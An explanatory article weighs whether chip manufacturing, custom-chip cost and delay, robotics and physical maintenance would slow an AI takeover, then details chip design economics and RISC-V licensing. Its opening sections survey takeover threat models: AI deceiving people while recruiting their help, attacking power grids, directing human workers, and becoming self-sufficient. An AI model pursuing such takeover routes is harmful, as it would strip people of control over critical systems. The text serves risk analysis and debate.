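# Hardware as a bottleneck on AI takeover: custom chips, robots and physical maintenance

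## What is the claim that hardware limits an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and resources and people cannot reverse it, whether or not people survive. Writers on the risks of AI disagree about how likely a takeover is and how fast it could happen. Much of the dispute about speed concerns hardware. A program can cross the internet in minutes, but the chips that run it come from a small number of factories, the electricity comes from a grid that breaks down, and people do most of the building and nearly all of the repairs. Proponents of the hardware argument conclude that no AI, however intelligent, could seize the world in days or weeks, because it would depend on machines that it could neither make nor repair.

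People who argue that hardware would limit an AI takeover are mostly responding to scenarios in which the takeover happens much faster. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, made his argument in May 2023 in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI. He had been reading *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches an AI that releases self-replicating nanotechnology or a lethal virus, and was surprised that Bostrom spent less than three pages on the concrete mechanics. A post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If that happened, the post points out, nobody would be left to run the power plants.

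### What an AI physically is

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for using them. When someone types a question, chips convert the words into numbers, multiply those by the weights in a fixed series of steps, and produce the next fragment of text. They repeat this process for each fragment that follows. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. This is several times the memory attached to a typical AI chip, so operators split one running copy across a group of connected chips.

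An AI model's weights are an ordinary computer file, and copying them costs very little. But a copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips and supplies the power.

A chip is a small piece of silicon that, in modern designs, carries billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Much AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as specialised chips, originally for computer graphics, that now handle the parallel processing involved in training and running AI models. Parallel processing means doing many small calculations at once, which suits the multiplication of weights. Companies buy GPUs off the shelf, whereas an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), or custom chip, is designed for a single purpose or customer. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which it designs for AI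 work, is an ASIC.

Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. Factories called fabs make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and Google relies on the fabs of the Taiwanese company TSMC. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave this example in a 2026 debate with Lee, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. She said that several AI companies have brought chip design in-house to some degree, but TSMC remains the bottleneck for all of them.

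Finished chips go into servers, and servers go into a data centre, which is one or more buildings full of networked computers. A data centre needs a large supply of electricity, cooling equipment, cables connecting it to outside networks, and staff to replace parts that fail.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles things under a computer's control. Factory arms bolted to the floor, self-driving cars and humanoids with legs and hands are all robots. The type of robot matters here because maintaining a data centre and its power supply involves many jobs in many places, and most robots in use today do only one job in one place.

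### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

People often discuss takeover together with loss of control, a weaker idea. Bengio and colleagues use that term for a scenario in which AI systems begin operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A program running undetected on rented servers could fit this description and have power over very little. In a takeover, the AI systems also control the things that matter to everyone else.

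*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation but may go on living, even prosperously. A takeover could lead to either. An AI that leaves people alive can still use their labour, so the hardware argument applies much less strongly to disempowerment than to extinction.

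### The premises

Nobody has written the argument down in one canonical form. Put together from its defenders, it runs as follows.

1. An AI needs chips. Without working chips and electricity, a model is only a file.

2. Better chips, or additional ones, are slow and costly to get. Companies such as TSMC and Intel spend billions of dollars on a single fab, as Understanding AI notes. AI Impacts adds that each step in the supply chain for advanced GPUs depends on a few key firms scattered around the world, and that much of the know-how is tacit: engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

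3. Chips and power systems fail without repair. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Other parts would give out sooner. Lee points to the large staffs that phone companies and online platforms employ to fix things as they break. Without those workers, he expects, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that relied on it.

4. Repair needs hands, and so does most other action in the physical world. Lee's illustration is the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard did not go and build one in his garage. The bomb took tens of thousands of workers, billions of dollars and six years, and at the end of it the decision on how to use the weapon belonged to President Truman.

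5. Robots cannot yet supply those hands. Lee wrote in 2023 that few if any robots could mend an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and that robots themselves break down and wait for a person to fix them. Better software would not remove the problem at once. As Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, observe, robots are physical objects, whereas software can simply be copied.

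6. So an AI must rely on people, and it cannot take over quickly.

The last line contains two conclusions. The first, that the AI would rely on people, follows more or less directly if the premises hold. The second, that a takeover would be slow, needs more support. It follows only if people would refuse to help or would notice what was going on, or if the AI would need years to build a replacement for them.

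Lee has tried to fill this gap in replies to readers of Understanding AI, where he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that sets out to build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out what they were building, and somebody would report it. If the AI moved to a deserted island, it would have to build ports and airports before the first factory, and governments would still probably notice the deliveries. He claims that such a project would draw attention and be stopped long before it became a global threat.

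AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion from the AI's need to practice. An AI that meant to replace its human suppliers could not be confident of running a chip industry or a power grid until it had tried, because these take particular skills as well as dexterity. Most people have the dexterity but could not run a chip factory. The AI would therefore have to practice, and although people may find it very hard to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, they would notice much more easily if it started manufacturing semiconductors.

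This reasoning also assumes an AI with long-term goals, since an AI indifferent to its own future would have no reason to protect its supply chain. AI Impacts acknowledges this assumption, but replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. It concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that the possibility of an AI doing something similar deserves attention.

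The premise about robots may hold for only a few decades. Lee allowed in 2023 that robots might do a large share of physical work by then, and that this would make a takeover more plausible. He rejected the "fast takeoff" story, in which an AI rapidly improves its own abilities and controls the world within months, weeks or even days.

### A first move, holding control, and surviving alone

"Taking over" can mean making a first hostile move, keeping control afterwards, or surviving with no people left. These stages could be years apart, and they require very different equipment.

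An AI's first move in a takeover may need no new hardware. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia used computers and a network connection to break into systems that ran part of Ukraine's power grid, and about 200,000 people lost electricity. An AI that did the same would need the chips it was already running on and some route into the target's systems, but no fab or robot. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that AI has no body by arguing that a robotic body is one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

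The Ukrainian case also shows that a first move may achieve little. Utility workers bypassed the computers and restored power within a few hours. To keep control, an AI would have to prevent such a recovery, or make people unwilling to attempt it, while keeping its own data centres running month after month. In principle, it could use human labour to do this. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can direct their work. This would require working data centres, communications, a good deal of ordinary industry and an obedient population, but no humanoid robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it, but he considers it technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans do at a reasonable cost.

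Surviving alone is by far the most demanding. If a plague killed everyone and a chip in a data centre burned out, a machine would have to replace the dead server. Once the spares ran out, a fab would have to make new chips. It would need wafers, which start as high-purity quartz from a specialised mine, and trucks, pumps and power stations would have to work at every stage. Every machine in that chain would wear out as well. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they have enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

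Estimates of timing can also differ between loss of control and extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. He expected the loss of control to come through economic competition or psychological influence over people, neither of which requires robots. A contributor to the discussion around *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* allows for a much longer interval, since an AI with secure control could take as long as it liked over whatever came next.

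### Who accepts the limit and who doubts it

Defenders of the hardware argument make different claims. Lee's is the broadest. He thinks any AI takeover would be gradual, lasting decades and leaving people time to change course. He therefore recommends keeping humans in charge of power plants, factories and weapons, and worrying less about giving every AI the right goals. AI Impacts makes a narrower claim, that an AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would probably be killing itself too. This doesn't rule out a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

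Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers only extinction. He and two colleagues studied how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or powerful greenhouse gases to kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he reports that this would be very hard, though not impossible, and would require four things of the AI. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The fourth requirement, which also features in the hardware argument, is that the AI keep operating without human support, because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

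Other writers expect the hardware limit to be brief, or doubt that it would protect people much while it lasted. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more capable than humans could still be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose views Luisa Rodriguez has summarised, imagines superintelligent AI in a data centre steering existing robots as they weld and build, perhaps after coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

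Cotra accepts part of the argument. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy, output there would fall by 100%, regardless of the machinery they left behind. She also agrees that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would stop running too. But she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She also expects this dependence to end soon, because the companies that make AI, chips and chip-making equipment will all be racing to automate their own work. In the 2026 debate, she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

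## Why does a custom chip cost so much and take so long?

The hardware argument assumes that new chips are slow and expensive to get, which is true of custom chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that the work before manufacture takes teams of hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. The paper comes from Verkor, a company that automates chip design and so benefits if conventional design looks expensive, but other estimates for the most advanced chips are of the same order of magnitude. A simple chip made with an old process can cost about $600,000. In both cases, most of the money pays for work that a company does once, whether it makes a hundred chips or a million.

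### From requirements to production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen stages, starting with planning. A company decides what the chip is for and sets targets for its speed, power use, size, cost and delivery date. It also talks to suppliers of wafers, memory and packaging, because they may have no capacity left if it waits.

Architects then divide the chip into blocks and use simulations to decide how much area to give to calculation and how much to memory. They also choose an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, and the company may have to pay a licence fee to use it.

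Next, engineers write the logic in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. They typically write only 20 to 30% of the logic themselves and license the rest from other companies as ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers.

Verification means testing or proving, before manufacture, that the design does what it should. It starts while engineers are still writing the logic. They simulate the design on millions of random inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For critical parts they can use mathematical proof, which covers every possible input but becomes impractical on large circuits. Wong and his co-authors estimate that verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. The first 90% of test cases go quickly, but the rest can take weeks because engineers have to write special tests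 for rare combinations of events.

Once the tests have covered what the team planned and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the logic and starts the physical layout. Software translates the code into logic gates, assigns each gate a place on the chip, and routes the wires between them. On a 5 GHz chip, signals have 0.2 nanoseconds to arrive before the next clock tick. If a path is too slow, engineers move gates or go back and change the logic. Programmers save months by writing the operating software during this work, using emulators, which are machines that imitate the unfinished chip at about 50 MHz.

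The final checks cover timing, power supply and the fab's design rules, which on advanced processes fill manuals of more than 1,000 pages. The team then sends the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the design, and the wafers pass through thousands of processing steps. Other machines cut the finished wafers into chips and package them. Engineers test the first chips on special boards, run some of them hot for days to expose early failures, and fit them into complete systems. Volume production begins only after these tests.

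Estimates of fabrication time vary. Wong and his co-authors give three to four months in their overview but eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon in their detailed account, and add that customers can save several weeks by paying for priority. In Tom's Hardware's *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*, Mohit Gupta, chief executive of the start-up TYLsemi, gives four to five months, plus about two more for assembly, testing and qualification. Before fabrication, he allows six months for the architecture and logic of a first-generation product and six to nine months from a mature design to tape-out. His stages add up to 18 to 22 months if none of them overlap and nothing goes wrong, with 12 to 15 of those months coming before tape-out. Gupta has a commercial interest in quoting a short schedule, and his relies on ready-made parts. OpenAI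 says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about sixteen months from the first hiring.

More engineers and computers can shorten the design stages, but after tape-out a team mostly has to wait. Given the figures above, even an AI that could design a perfect chip in an afternoon would have to wait four to seven months for tested copies.

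An AI seeking a custom chip would also need other companies to cooperate. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply the design software for every advanced chip. The layout also has to follow the fab's process design kit, a package of rules and models that describes what the fab can make. Except for a few old processes, fabs release these kits only under non-disclosure agreements. In 2020, Google and the manufacturer SkyWater published a complete kit for a 130-nanometre process, which is more than twenty years old.

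### Bugs and re-spins

A software company can fix a bug with an update. Chip designers can sometimes work around a fault by changing the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Otherwise they must correct the layout, pay for new masks and wait for another batch of wafers, which the industry calls a re-spin. A small correction may change only the masks for some of the wiring, but a larger one usually requires a full new set and another round of verification.

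Most projects need at least one. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on ASICs and similar chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA surveyed 604 people, 320 of them on such projects, so the 5% amounts to roughly sixteen respondents. They also reported that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were late. The company sells verification tools, and a sample of this size can't support precise conclusions, but the decline is not new. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30%, which had fallen to 24% before the 2024 survey. (Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable.)

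Custom chips are expensive and slow to develop partly because a chip can fail even when every block in it has passed its tests. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes many of the hardest failures to interactions between the hardware, its software, its power supply and its workload. Different teams often test these separately, so they first run together under real conditions on the finished chip.

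Repeated re-spins can add years. Intel first switched on Ice Lake, a server processor, in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) counts twelve versions of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, which Intel was still correcting two years after first switching it on. Nvidia, which has its own extensive verification system, often gets through this phase in less than a year. Companies new to chip design do worse. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that first-time success had fallen especially sharply among carmakers, cloud companies and others that used to buy their chips, and SemiAnalysis blames such delays for ending chip projects at Meta and Microsoft.

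### Mask prices and the one-off bill

Non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) is everything a company spends before it has a chip to sell. The cost of masks rises faster than any other part of NRE from one manufacturing generation, or node, to the next. Nodes have names such as 28 or 3 nanometres (nm), and newer ones pack more transistors into the same area. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) collects mask prices for older nodes, and *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one for 5 nm.

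| Process node | Price of one mask set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | Khazraee and colleagues |
| 180 nm | $105,000 | Khazraee and colleagues |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | Khazraee and colleagues |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | Khazraee and colleagues |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | Khazraee and colleagues |
| 7 nm | over $10 million | SemiAnalysis |
| 5 nm | about $30 million | Liu and colleagues |
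| 3 nm | approaching $40 million | SemiAnalysis |
| 2 nm | over $30 million | Krishna and colleagues |

The figures for 7 nm and below are outsiders' estimates, which is probably why 2 nm looks no more expensive than 3 nm. Prices rise because newer chips have more layers, each needing its own mask, and because the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light. This light doesn't pass through ordinary transparent masks, so mask makers have to build mirrors out of special materials. According to Liu and colleagues, one of these mirror masks costs five to eight times as much as an ordinary mask.

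Engineers are the other large expense. The University of Cambridge's *ASIC costing*, a teaching example from 2011–12, budgets $1.25 million for ten hardware engineers over six months, $4 million for twenty software engineers over a year, and $3 million for a 45 nm mask set. Software makes up almost half of these costs. The design tools can cost more than the people who use them. In late 2016, Khazraee and colleagues put a San Diego layout engineer's salary at $95,000 a year and the engineer's software licences at $20,000 a month.

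Licensed blocks also cost more on newer nodes. In the same 2016 prices, the blocks that connect a chip to ordinary memory cost about $275,000 at 130 nm and $875,000 at 16 nm. Making prototypes also means paying for the first wafers, their packaging and the test equipment. TrendForce reports a price of roughly $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, so ten would cost about $300,000, or about 1% of the price of the masks.

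Masks' share of the one-off cost depends on the project. Khazraee and colleagues estimated the one-off cost of a Bitcoin-mining chip at $602,000 on a 180 nm process, with masks making up 17%. At 16 nm, they estimated $6.5 million for the same kind of chip, with masks making up 88%, and $8.6 million for a deep-learning chip.

AI processors on newer nodes cost much more than that, but the amount varies widely. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates $35 million for a 7 nm chip that runs language models, including labour and server design. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that produced 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the start-up Taalas spent only $30 million and employed 24 people to make its first product, a 6 nm AI chip with 53 billion transistors. It saved money partly by building a chip that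 runs a single AI model. By comparison, AMD's MI455X, a general-purpose AI processor, has 320 billion transistors on twelve separate pieces of silicon made on two different nodes, with stacked memory alongside.

A company spends billions when it develops a family of processors, along with the software customers need to use them, and replaces the whole family every year or two. Manufacturing adds to this. Making a million chips at $3,000 each costs $3 billion, several times the one-off cost of even an expensive design.

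### The industry estimates

The figures that journalists quote most often come from a consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it estimated that designing a 5 nm chip cost $542 million. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports IBS's later estimate for 2 nm, which includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Shilov notes that IBS assumes a fairly large chip and a company with no earlier designs that builds everything from scratch. Start-ups usually license what they can and design something smaller, while established firms can reuse blocks and code from their last chip.

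Other writers have since misdescribed the $725 million figure. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) presents it as the cost of bringing TSMC's 2 nm manufacturing process from research to mass production, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that it covers a platform of several chips.

Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* criticises the method behind these estimates. Early ones extrapolated from an industry roadmap that ended in 2016, and many people assumed that new chips would keep growing until they filled the largest area a lithography machine can print. AI chips turned out to be simpler in one respect, since many repeat a small calculating unit thousands of times. IBS also cut its own estimate for a 16 or 14 nm chip from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. Semiconductor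 Engineering estimates that a similar reduction would lower the 5 nm estimate to about $280 million and put a 7 nm chip at $160 million.

Even the discounted figure for 7 nm is more than twice what SemiAnalysis's start-ups spent. But the network-chip company Innovium raised $150 million to build its first chip, and Semiconductor Engineering accepts that the published numbers are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. A newcomer's first advanced AI chip seems more likely to cost between $30 million and $400 million than $725 million. The largest AI developers can afford any of these sums, so the delay is a more serious obstacle for them than the price.

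### When a custom chip pays for itself

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022) separates the one-off cost from the recurring cost of wafers, packaging and testing. Spreading the one-off cost over every chip produced gives:

cost per chip = one-off cost / number made + cost of making one

Suppose a company spends $400 million designing a chip that costs $3,000 to make, and each chip replaces a GPU it would have bought for $30,000. It saves $27,000 per chip, so it needs about 14,800 chips to break even. If it needs only 5,000, GPUs would cost $150 million, while custom chips would cost $415 million including design.

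A small project on an old node might have a one-off cost of $600,000, close to the estimate for the 180 nm Bitcoin chip. Tekmos' *Choosing an affordable ASIC technology* prices a 180 nm part at $12.50. If each chip replaces a $100 component, it saves $87.50, and the project breaks even at about 6,900 chips.

| Number made | Leading-edge chip ($400 million + $3,000 each) | Old-node chip ($600,000 + $12.50 each) |
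|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $403,000 | $612.50 |
| 10,000 | $43,000 | $72.50 |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $18.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,400 | $13.10 |

Whether a custom chip pays for itself depends heavily on the price of the chip it replaces. *imec on the Benefits of ASICs and How to Seize Them* (Nenni, 2025) gives an example from the research centre imec of a 7 nm design with a one-off cost of about $40 million and a unit price of $50 to $60, against $90 to $100 for a comparable commercial processor. At a saving of about $40 per chip, the buyer needs a million chips to break even, which takes four years at imec's assumed volume of 250,000 a year. If the chip replaced GPUs priced at $30,000 each, the buyer would recover the $40 million after about 1,500 chips.

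These sums are based on one custom chip doing the work of one GPU. They leave out electricity, which often favors a custom chip, and the delay before the chip arrives, which counts against it. *Chiplet Cloud* cites an estimate that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year, so a $35 million chip only had to be 1.14 times as cost-effective to pay for itself within a year. But a chip that will arrive in two years can't help a buyer who needs computing power this month.

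### Cheaper options

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the owner can rewire after manufacture. Changing the design doesn't require new masks or a wait for a fab, so the owner can fix a bug the same day. However, an FPGA is slower and uses more energy than a custom chip (ASIC). Krishna and colleagues' automated system designed the same encryption circuit for both. The FPGA version processed over 100 gigabits per second, while the 7 nm ASIC version, which nobody manufactured, reached over 400 in analysis. Nenni reports that an ASIC commonly uses five to ten times less power than an FPGA or a collection of separate chips. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that high-end FPGAs often cost about as much as GPUs.

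Using an old node cuts the price of masks and licensed blocks, but the chip uses more energy. Khazraee and colleagues found that masks cost 89 times as much at 16 nm as at 250 nm, while each operation used 152 times as much energy at 250 nm as at 16 nm. An old node can still save money on simple, repetitive work. Their 180 nm Bitcoin server cost about $3,400 and did the work of some 178 graphics cards at $400 each, so nine servers would have saved enough on hardware to cover the chip's one-off cost. Old nodes suit AI less well. For their deep-learning chip, which had to respond within a time limit, they ruled out every node older than 40 nm.

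Customers can also share a set of masks. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE* describes how a fab divides the area that a mask exposes, typically 20 by 20 mm, into 5 mm squares and sells each to a different customer. On newer nodes, 16 nm and below, the smallest slot that some services sell is 2 by 2 mm and costs close to $100,000, according to the *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023). A slot that size is big enough to test an idea, but it is less than 0.5% of the largest area a lithography machine can print, and the biggest AI chips fill almost all of that area. Sharing also wastes money in volume production, because most of every wafer is used for other customers' chips. A customer that wants the whole wafer can instead put three or four layers on one mask. According to Tekmos' *Explaining NRE*, this saves up to 75% of the mask cost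 but doubles the cost of wafers.

Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins in one package to act as a single chip. A company can design only the piece that does its special calculation and buy the rest. Smaller pieces are also less likely to contain a defect. TYLsemi, which sells chiplets, estimates that 100,000 processors would cost $150 million if built from chiplets and $350 million as single large chips, though it stresses that the numbers are illustrative. But packaging becomes much harder. Intel's Ponte Vecchio GPU, built from 47 pieces, arrived years late and fell well short of its original performance targets.

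The last option is to keep most of the masks and change a few. Gate arrays are an old form of this. The fab prepares wafers full of unconnected gates, and each customer pays only for the masks that wire them together. Reed (2016) gives a production cycle of three to four weeks, instead of four months. The customer has to work with the gates already on the wafer.

The same method can fix an AI model permanently into silicon. Liu and colleagues estimate that building the 120 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-oss directly into the transistors would take more than 200 different mask sets and cost $6 billion. They simulated, but did not build, a design that encodes the weights in the upper wiring instead, so that sixteen chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. This would cut the one-off cost to $184 million, including $64.6 million for masks. A later set of chips with new weights would cost $44.3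 million.

Taalas has wired Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model into a single chip. To change the model, the company alters two of the chip's about 100 layers, and it claims it can start shipping cards two months after receiving new weights, according to AI Central. Its chief executive told The Next Platform (2026) that the next generation could hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need at least fifty chips. The chip also has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, but a full retraining means making new chips and throwing the old ones away.

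## What does an open instruction set such as RISC-V save?

A company that designs its own chip usually includes at least one general-purpose processor, and it may have to pay another company for the right to do so. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone can use without a licence fee. This can save a noticeable part of the design budget for a small chip made with an old process. It probably saves a few per cent on a leading-edge AI chip, because most of the money goes on work that the instruction set doesn't affect.

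### One instruction

The RISC-V instruction ADD x5, x6, x7 tells the processor to add the numbers in registers 6 and 7, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and store the sum in register 5. In memory, the instruction is a string of 32 bits (ones and zeros). Five bits identify each of the three registers, and the other 17 identify the operation as addition.

Every RISC-V processor responds to the ADD instruction in the same way, so programmers can write software for chips that don't exist yet. But the definition of ADD doesn't specify a circuit, so engineers still have to decide how to build the adder, how many instructions to process at once and how much memory to put nearby. *Instruction Sets Should Be Free* (Asanović and Patterson, 2014) distinguishes an instruction set, which is an interface specification, from its implementation. The paper compares two processors made with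 the same 40 nm process, one using RISC-V and one using the instruction set of the British company Arm. The RISC-V processor was slightly faster and took up about half the area, although a comparison of two designs can't show how much of the difference came from the instruction set.

A core is a processor design that engineers can place in a larger chip. Some RISC-V cores are free, but companies such as SiFive charge for theirs. RISC-V's open licence does not cover the other parts a chip needs, which include memory, connections to other chips and, in an AI chip, circuits for multiplying weights.

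### What Arm charges

For a company that wants a processor core, the obvious alternative to RISC-V is to license a design from Arm. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), more than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 contained its processors, and its revenue that year was $4.92 billion. heise's *ARM* divides this into $2.6 billion from royalties and $2.3 billion from licences.

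Most of Arm's customers license finished cores. A few hold an architecture licence, which lets them design their own cores around Arm's instruction set. Asanović and Patterson counted about fifteen such companies in 2014. SemiAnalysis' *Arm and a Leg* explains that finished cores usually carry the higher royalty because they save the customer a lot of design work.

The cheapest way to get Arm's cores is Flexible Access, which costs $85,000 a year and allows any number of tape-outs. Customers also pay a fee at tape-out for the designs they use in a commercial chip, then a royalty on each chip they ship. Neil Parris reports in *How Arm Flexible Access helps silicon startups prototype and tape out faster* that Arm waives the annual fee for start-ups with up to $50 million in funding and $5 million in revenue. Larger customers can buy Total Access, a subscription that covers more of Arm's designs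 and has no published price. In March 2026, Arm had 329 Flexible Access licences and 56 Total Access licences outstanding.

Royalties usually depend on the chip's price. Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, gives a typical rate of about 5% for a processor design and about 10% for a compute subsystem, a larger block that Arm has assembled and tested. On a $1,000 processor, Arm would receive about $50 for a design or $100 for a subsystem. Rene Haas (2025), Arm's chief executive, says in *Message from Arm CEO* that the royalty typically rises with the number of Arm cores on a chip and with how advanced they are.

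A company that chooses RISC-V pays nothing for the instruction set and doesn't need permission to design a core. If it also uses a free core, it avoids the rest of Arm's fees. Many companies pay for a core anyway. The *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), published by RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, says verification was such a burden that companies began licensing cores others had already tested. SiFive planned to make custom chips for customers, but found this far harder than expected and switched to selling cores.

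### Why Berkeley made it free

Krste Asanović and his students Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee started RISC-V at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, with David Patterson as their mentor. They wanted an instruction set for their research and teaching, but Arm restricted the use of its instruction set. Arm's also lacked 64-bit addresses at the time, so it couldn't handle large memories.

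In 2014, Asanović and Patterson argued that the whole industry should use a free instruction set, and they could find no good technical reason to keep one proprietary. Owners held patents on quirks of their instruction sets, and negotiating a licence took 6 to 24 months and could cost $1 million to $10 million, which excluded universities and companies that made only a few chips. People outside the owner's company already wrote most of the software for an instruction set. An instruction set could also disappear with its owner, as two did when the computer maker DEC collapsed. Asanović and Patterson expected free instruction sets to encourage people to share processor cores, which would spread the cost of design, expose more errors and make it harder for governments to hide back doors.

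Soon after the paper came out, an engineer at Rumble Technologies read it and moved an FPGA-based camera from another instruction set to RISC-V in three weeks. RISC-V International considers the camera the first commercial RISC-V product.

### The saving on two chips

For a rough comparison using the costs in the previous section, suppose one company designs a small controller on a 180 nm process for $600,000 and pays $12.50 for each finished chip. It also pays $170,000 for two years of Arm's Flexible Access scheme. Another company spends $400 million designing an AI chip that costs $3,000 to make. It pays Arm $10 million, the top of the range in 2014, for the core that controls the chip. Both companies make 100,000 chips and pay a 5% royalty on the unit cost.

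| | Small controller | Leading-edge AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design and masks | $600,000 | $400 million |
| Making 100,000 chips | $1.25 million | $300 million |
| Arm access or licence | $170,000 | $10 million |
| Arm royalties | $62,500 | $15 million |
| Arm's share of spending before production | 22% | 2% |
| Arm's share of total spending | 11% | 3% |

The controller's figures leave out Arm's unpublished tape-out fee, so the real saving could be larger. For a start-up that qualifies for free access, the saving could be much smaller. In 2014, when even a cheap licence cost $1 million, Arm's fee alone would have exceeded the controller's design budget. RISC-V removed a serious barrier for small producers, but Arm has since lowered that barrier too.

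A free core can also cost more to use than a licensed one if it needs extra testing. At the 2016 rates that Khazraee and colleagues reported for San Diego, $170,000 would pay for one layout engineer and the necessary software for about six months. A company that spent longer than that fixing a free core would have saved money by licensing one from Arm.

For the AI chip, Arm's $10 million is about a third of the price of one 5 nm mask set. The company would still have to verify the chip, and Wong and colleagues report that one full test run on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours. It would also have to license or build the circuits that connect the chip to memory and other chips, and pay the fab $300 million.

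The royalty is the least certain part of the estimate. If the company sold its AI chip for $30,000 and paid 5% of that price, it would owe Arm $1,500 per chip, or half the cost of making it. Child's 5% applies to chips that are mainly processors, and Arm would probably accept much less for a small core on an AI chip. Still, a fee linked to the selling price gives companies that make expensive chips a reason to use RISC-V for minor jobs. An AI that made chips for its own use would have no selling price on which to base a royalty.

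### NeCTAr, a student AI chip

Most of the computation on an AI accelerator takes place in large blocks of circuits that multiply and add. A processor core fetches data for these blocks and starts them. Engineers can design the blocks without choosing the core's instruction set.

*NeCTAr* (Schmulbach, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a small 16 nm chip that students at Berkeley built in a class, with four RISC-V cores and four multiplication engines placed next to its memory. A core writes a row of numbers to an engine, then the address and spacing of the data to multiply them by and the number of operations. The engine does the multiplications and the core reads back the results. The core accesses the engine's controls through ordinary memory addresses, so an Arm core could operate the same engine with little or no change to the arithmetic circuits.

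NeCTAr has four more accelerators for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. The cores send them commands through extra RISC-V instructions that the students added. Supporting another instruction set would mean redesigning that connection, but the multiplication would work the same way.

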